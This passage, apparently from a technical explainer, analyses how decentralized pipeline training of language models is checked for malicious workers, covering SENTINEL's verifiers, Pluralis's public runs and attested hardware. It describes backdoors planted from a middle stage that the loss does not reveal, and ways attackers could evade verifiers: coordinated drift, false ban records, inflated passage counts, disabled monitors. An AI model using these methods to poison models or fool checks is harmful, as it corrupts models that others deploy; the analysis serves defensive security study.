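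The loss is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, because it is an average over ordinary text. Suppose one passage in a million contains the trigger and the backdoor raises the loss on that passage by 10. The average rises by 0.00001, while changing the random seed moved the final loss of the SENTINEL runs by several thousandths. Su and colleagues' attack on an image classifier likewise left accuracy almost unchanged. A stable loss is evidence that training still works on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that every worker computed what it was supposed to.

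Research on running trained models across strangers' machines supports the same conclusion. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, found that deliberately chosen changes to activations made a model fail nearly all its tasks, even though the changes were no larger than the ordinary differences between GPUs. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on its performance.

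### What SENTINEL claims to prevent

The backdoor result is consistent with SENTINEL's stated aim. Dolatabadi and colleagues focus on disruption and list backdoors among the open problems. Their theorem is about whether training converges, and a model with a backdoor can converge as well as one without.

The defence is sound, but it supports only the claim that undetected manipulation has little effect on convergence. A client who plans to deploy the model needs the much stronger claim that undetected manipulation is harmless.

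One part of SENTINEL's design does address poisoning. Honest workers run the first layer and the last two, partly because an attacker there could tamper with the text or the labels directly. But in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker held a middle stage, which SENTINEL assigns to untrusted workers.

Replicas might offer some protection. In the backdoor experiment, the attacker had the only copy of its stage, so the finished model contained whatever weights the attacker left. In a grid with eight replicas, the others would keep their own copies. This protection weakens if replicas also exchange weights. In the public run that Snewin describes, the workers at each stage directly averaged some of their weights every five gradient steps, because failed exchanges had left their copies slightly different. SENTINEL checks activations and activation gradients, so altered weights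 could spread this way without passing through a verifier.

Gensyn, where several of the backdoor researchers work, warns in *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary for general readers, that verification systems based on learning may provide no security against such attacks. Gensyn also develops Verde, a competing approach, and the backdoor experiment did not test any verification system. Altered weights do change a stage's activations, which SENTINEL examines instead of the loss, but neither team reports an experiment that tests whether a backdoor changes them enough to cross SENTINEL's limits. Exact recomputation would expose the altered weights however small their effect, if the verifier knew which weights the stage was supposed to have.

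## Who must still be trusted, and what open training runs check

Every defence against false signals depends on some machine that the attacker does not control. Robust averaging needs an honest majority of replicas, and Verde needs one honest provider and an honest referee. SENTINEL needs more than either, because its verifiers cannot repeat a stage's computation and must compare each signal with what honest workers usually send.

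### What SENTINEL takes on trust

Dolatabadi and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The verifiers are honest. In SWARM parallelism these are the trainer nodes, which the run's coordinator operates.
- Honest workers hold the first layer and the last two.
- Only honest workers take part in the warm-up.
- Fewer than half of the replicas at each stage are malicious.

They also advise the operator to keep at least one trusted worker at every stage for the whole run, since volunteers may leave at any time.

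The main argument for trusted trainer nodes is that a coordinator can afford to run them all, at about $0.15 an hour each against $1.21 for a worker. Trainer nodes also handle the training text, so an outsider running one could poison the data or read private material. A run that let volunteers operate trainer nodes would need some way to authenticate them, which the team leaves to future work.

A malicious worker that held the first layer or one of the last two could swap the text or the labels. The workers in between would then compute correctly on false data, and their signals might look normal to every verifier.

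SENTINEL's SWARM version also depends on a shared directory, though the paper does not list this dependency. Trainer nodes use the directory to record violations and bans, and it also lists the available workers. In Agora, the training system that Pluralis Research uses for its public runs, Avraham and colleagues keep this directory on the machines that do the training. If volunteers' machines store the ban records, a malicious one might erase its own violations or ban an honest worker. The published pseudocode for SENTINEL has no safeguard against this, although the software may have one.

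### How much the operator has to supply

One objection is that all this recentralizes the run. Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that operators commonly start training on machines they control. In their example, the operator trains a 40-layer model alone on 40 machines, one per layer. After this warm-up, volunteers add seven more copies of the pipeline, which brings the total to 320 workers and leaves the operator controlling 12.5% of them.

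That figure leaves out the honest first layer and last two layers. Those three layers have 24 workers, and the operator's own pipeline supplies only three of them. An operator that did not want to trust strangers there would have to run the other 21 too, for a total of 61 of the 320 machines, or 19%. At $1.21 an hour each, the 61 machines would cost about $74 an hour, compared with $388 for all 320.

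Volunteers would still supply four fifths of the GPUs, which suits an operator who mainly wants cheap computation. But whoever runs the verifiers can exclude any worker and stop the run at any time, so the arrangement does not suit people who want a model that no single company can control. Volunteers also cannot check the verifiers. In a network that pays for work, a dishonest operator could ban workers to avoid paying them.

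### How long the warm-up has to last

The team tested when the checks can safely begin. Three of the eight replicas at each attacked stage sent disguised noise in place of their activations. When the checks began early, they caught most attackers but also flagged many honest workers, because signals change so quickly at the start of training that recent ones are a poor guide to what is normal. Precision settled after about 1,000 steps.

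A 1,000-step warm-up is a fifth of the standard 5,000-step run but only about 3% of the 30,000-step runs. It would therefore be a small burden on a long run if it did not have to grow with the model.

The proposed deployment would have less warm-up data than the experiments, in which all eight replicas were present and honest during the warm-up. The 40-layer example has only one replica, so each verifier would store 100 distances over 100 steps instead of 800. One outlier among 100 is 1%, far above the 0.01% false-alarm target for activations in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The running average would also be based on an eighth as much text. The limits would therefore be rougher when strangers join, and the experiments did not cover that handover.

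### Attackers that start together

In the standard runs, only a quarter of the malicious workers began attacking at the same time. The team varied this share in a separate test, again with disguised noise and three attackers among the eight replicas at each of 13 stages. Detection worked well until about 60% of the attackers started together, which is about 23 of the 39, or slightly fewer than two per stage. Beyond that, the verifiers flagged many more honest workers.

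In the mixed-attack test, where all the attackers started together, the verifiers also flagged some honest workers, but the final loss stayed close to normal. False alarms are still dangerous because each wrong ban raises the attackers' share of the stage. If a stage has five honest workers and three malicious ones, two wrong bans leave three of each, so the honest workers no longer have a majority.

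The test covers only the timing of the attacks. Attackers who exchange information could also, for example, agree to drift in the same direction, pulling the running average that way. Wrongly banning honest workers would also make it easier for attackers to trigger the rule that clears all flags when a verifier flags more than half of a stage's remaining workers. If one honest worker of eight were banned, four attackers among the remaining seven could trigger it by sending similar false signals.

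### How many attackers random assignment can absorb

An operator cannot tell in advance which volunteers are malicious. The best it can do is to assign workers to stages at random, so that attackers are unlikely to gather at one stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove how many attackers this can absorb. With *p* stages, *d* replicas at each and *b* malicious workers in all, every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

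b ≤ dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε)).

The proof has three steps:

1. Treat each worker as malicious with probability q = b/(dp), independently of the others. A stage then has qd malicious workers on average.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, shows that a given stage has at least d/2 malicious workers with a probability of at most exp(−2d × (½ − q)²).
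3. The chance that this happens at any of the *p* stages is at most *p* times as large. Setting that product equal to ε and solving for *b* gives the formula.

For the standard grid of 16 stages and eight replicas, with ε = 0.05, the limit is 64 − 16 × √(4 × 5.77), or −12.9. Because the limit is negative, the lemma gives no guarantee for this grid, which the team used in most of its experiments. With 16 stages, the formula allows one malicious worker only if each stage has at least 12 replicas.

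Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the risk. The last column of the table gives the exact probability when each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious.

| Replicas at each of 16 stages | Workers | Malicious workers the lemma allows | Chance that some stage lacks an honest majority at 25% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | None | 86% |
| 16 | 256 | 19 (7%) | 36% |
| 30 | 480 | 91 (19%) | 4% |
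| 100 | 1,600 | 528 (33%) | About one in a million |

With eight replicas, each stage has an 11.4% chance of having four or more malicious workers. The risk that this happens in at least one of the 16 stages is 1 − 0.886¹⁶, or 85.5%. If honest workers hold the first stage and the last two, 13 stages are exposed and the risk is 79%. If the operator also keeps one trusted worker at each of those 13 stages, attackers need four of the other seven places, and the risk is still 61%.

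For the 16-stage grid with eight replicas, the risk rises from about 8% when 10% of participants are malicious to 99.9% at 37.5%, the share in the harder experiments.

The experiments avoided this problem because the team placed the attackers evenly, with exactly two or three among the eight replicas at each exposed stage. This is a fair test of SENTINEL when its assumption holds. But a small network that assigned workers at random would often violate that assumption if attackers were as common as in the experiments.

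Dolatabadi and colleagues defend their high shares of attackers as a worst case. They list eight earlier studies of robust averaging that assume between 19% and 47% malicious workers, and they expect visible checks to deter many attackers in practice. But an attacker who can register many machines can easily raise their share, because the share in the lemma is a fraction of workers, not of the people who control them.

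The lemma also requires random assignment, but open runs have practical reasons to assign workers differently. Agora's Authorizer sends each newcomer to a stage that is short of workers, so an attacker who connects several machines when one stage is short might get several places there. Workers can also leave and return for another chance at a useful place. In one 40-day run, Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

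### Pluralis's public runs

Pluralis Research has held three public runs in which volunteers host pipeline stages, according to its system overview, *What is Agora?*

| Run | Date | Tokens processed | How activations travel between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | Through trainer nodes |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 531.8 billion | Through trainer nodes |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | Directly from worker to worker |

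The 7.5-billion-parameter run had 303 active participants, and its only protection was a weak check on the workers' code, although Snewin writes that an open system has to expect attackers.

Avraham and colleagues call the 8-billion-parameter run permissionless, since anyone could apply, but the Authorizer verified each machine's software package before admitting it. This check stops casual tampering. It does not cover the numbers the machine later sends, and the owner still controls the machine.

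Other parts of the design limit what a contributor can do, although the team introduced them for reliability:

- Only machines belonging to Pluralis computed the averages of the replicas' weights. Contributors sent their weights and received the result, so they could falsify their own share but not the average itself.
- Contributors downloaded their starting weights from checkpoints that Pluralis machines had saved, and not from other workers, who could have passed on damaged ones.
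- A contributor whose weights were out of date spent 400 steps only receiving updates. For another 100 steps it processed real batches, but its weights did not yet count in the average. A malicious newcomer could therefore send false activations well before it could influence the averaged weights.
- Each worker ran a monitor that shut it down after certain failures, such as invalid values in its gradients or two failed averaging rounds out of three. An attacker who controls the software could simply disable such a monitor.

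The averaging itself was open to abuse. Each replica updated its weights using only its own gradients, and every 20 steps the replicas averaged a small part of their weights, counting each worker in proportion to the number of passages it had processed. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single sender can move a weighted average of gradients to any value. The same applies to averaged weights, unless something else limits the values sent. If workers also report their own passage counts, a malicious one could overstate its count to gain more influence over the average.

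During the run, the documentation by Avraham and colleagues listed defence against hostile participants as future work that was "not yet implemented". The *SENTINEL* paper had appeared two months earlier, and Dolatabadi was also one of the lead researchers on Agora. The company therefore had a method that suited its trainer nodes but did not use it in its largest public run.

The run ended close to a centralized reference run, but this is little evidence of how it would have coped with attackers, because contributors did only part of the work. At one moment in May 2026, the dashboard kept by Avraham and colleagues showed Pluralis's own machines supplying 92% of the computing power. Contributors supplied the other 8%, about 2,300 trillion operations per second, which is roughly the capacity of two or three H100 data-centre GPUs. The dashboard listed 61 machines, or about nine for each of the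 model's seven stages. The honest-majority lemma would again give no guarantee for a network of that size, but Pluralis had little need of one because it controlled most of the computing power.

The contributors' share may have been higher at other times. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in the full sense and required specific Pluralis machines. They aim for a protocol that works without a central coordinator.

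### When no trusted machine relays the signals

The 13-billion-parameter run moved closer to that aim and further from SENTINEL. Its workers sent activations directly to each other, no longer through the trainer nodes that would have served as verifiers. According to *Training Architecture*, a page of Pluralis Research's documentation for the system, first-stage workers take text from their assigned part of the data and pass their output straight to a worker at the next stage. A central service called the Metadata Store records who is taking part and how far each worker has got.

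In this design, the coordinator still controls the records but no longer sees the signals. To use SENTINEL, the operator would have to restore the relays or find another way to show the signals to a verifier. Workers could send the verifier a copy, but a malicious worker could send it a correct copy and pass a false activation to the next stage. If the receiving worker also reported a hash of what it got, the verifier could detect a mismatch but could not tell which of the two workers had lied. Lu and colleagues added a trusted server to their scheme of duplicated layers because of the same problem.

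If volunteers run the workers at the first stage, they also choose what enters the model, and SENTINEL's assumption that those workers are honest no longer holds.

People who study these networks disagree about how serious the gap is. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that problems of trust were important but would not prevent training at scale, and saw limited bandwidth as the greater obstacle. Pluralis Research has since shown that compressed signals can cross home internet connections, which supports the second half of that judgement. Pluralis is more cautious about trust. Its *ICML Workshop*, an account of a meeting it co-organized, lists robustness to malicious participants and verification without trusted parties among the field's "hard open problems".

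### Runs without untrusted stages

Covenant-72B gave every participant the whole model, so strangers exchanged only pseudo-gradients and did not have to trust each other's activations. This excluded anyone without a large data-centre server. According to 0G Labs (2026), a company with a competing system, 70 contributors took part.

Having the whole model also makes a contribution easier to judge. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment system in which a validator measures the loss before and after applying one participant's pseudo-gradient. In the three-weight model, an honest replica's gradients lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.224. Applied alone, the gradients from the row with the false activation of 10 would raise it to 2.60, so the row would earn nothing.

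A validator cannot score a pipeline worker this directly, because a stage's output affects the loss only through the later stages. If the loss rises, any worker on the route could be responsible. Scoring by the loss would not reveal a backdoor either. Participants also have to trust the validator, which decides what text to test on and how much to pay.

Among open networks with untrusted pipeline stages, Quinque and colleagues' system checks more than Pluralis's runs did, because its validators rerun part of the work.

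Some projects rely partly on public scrutiny. Templar Research's *grail-v0* is an open network for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It has its own verification procedure, but it also publishes all its code and streams its training metrics live, so outsiders can inspect the rules by which participants earn money and notice a collapse as it happens.

### Attested hardware

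Another option is to verify the worker through its hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that isolates a running program from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. If the owner of stage 2 replaced the training software with a program that sends 10 instead of 1, the attestation would identify the wrong program and the next stage could reject the result.

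0G Labs plans to use trusted execution environments to verify a public training run. In March 2026 it announced that it had begun to retrain, in the open, a 107-billion-parameter model that it first trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. Its chief technology officer, Ming Wu, argues in a company press release that incentives are not sufficient when runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that "the hardware needs to prove it". The company sells infrastructure for such runs, and these statements describe its intentions, not results.

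Attestation takes far less computation than repeating the work, and it could catch manipulations too small to stand out. It could also expose a worker that secretly changed its weights, if the protected program itself loads the weights, applies every update and signs each output. The machine's owner can interfere with any of these steps that run in the unprotected part of the machine.

The method moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the keys that sign the attestations. An attacker who extracts such a key can forge attestations, and volunteers have the chips at home, where they can tamper with them for as long as they like. An attestation also doesn't show whether the training text was clean or whether a faulty chip made an arithmetic error.

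Requiring attested hardware would also restrict who can take part. Nvidia offers this protection on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, but not on the consumer cards that made up most of the contributed machines in the 8-billion-parameter run.
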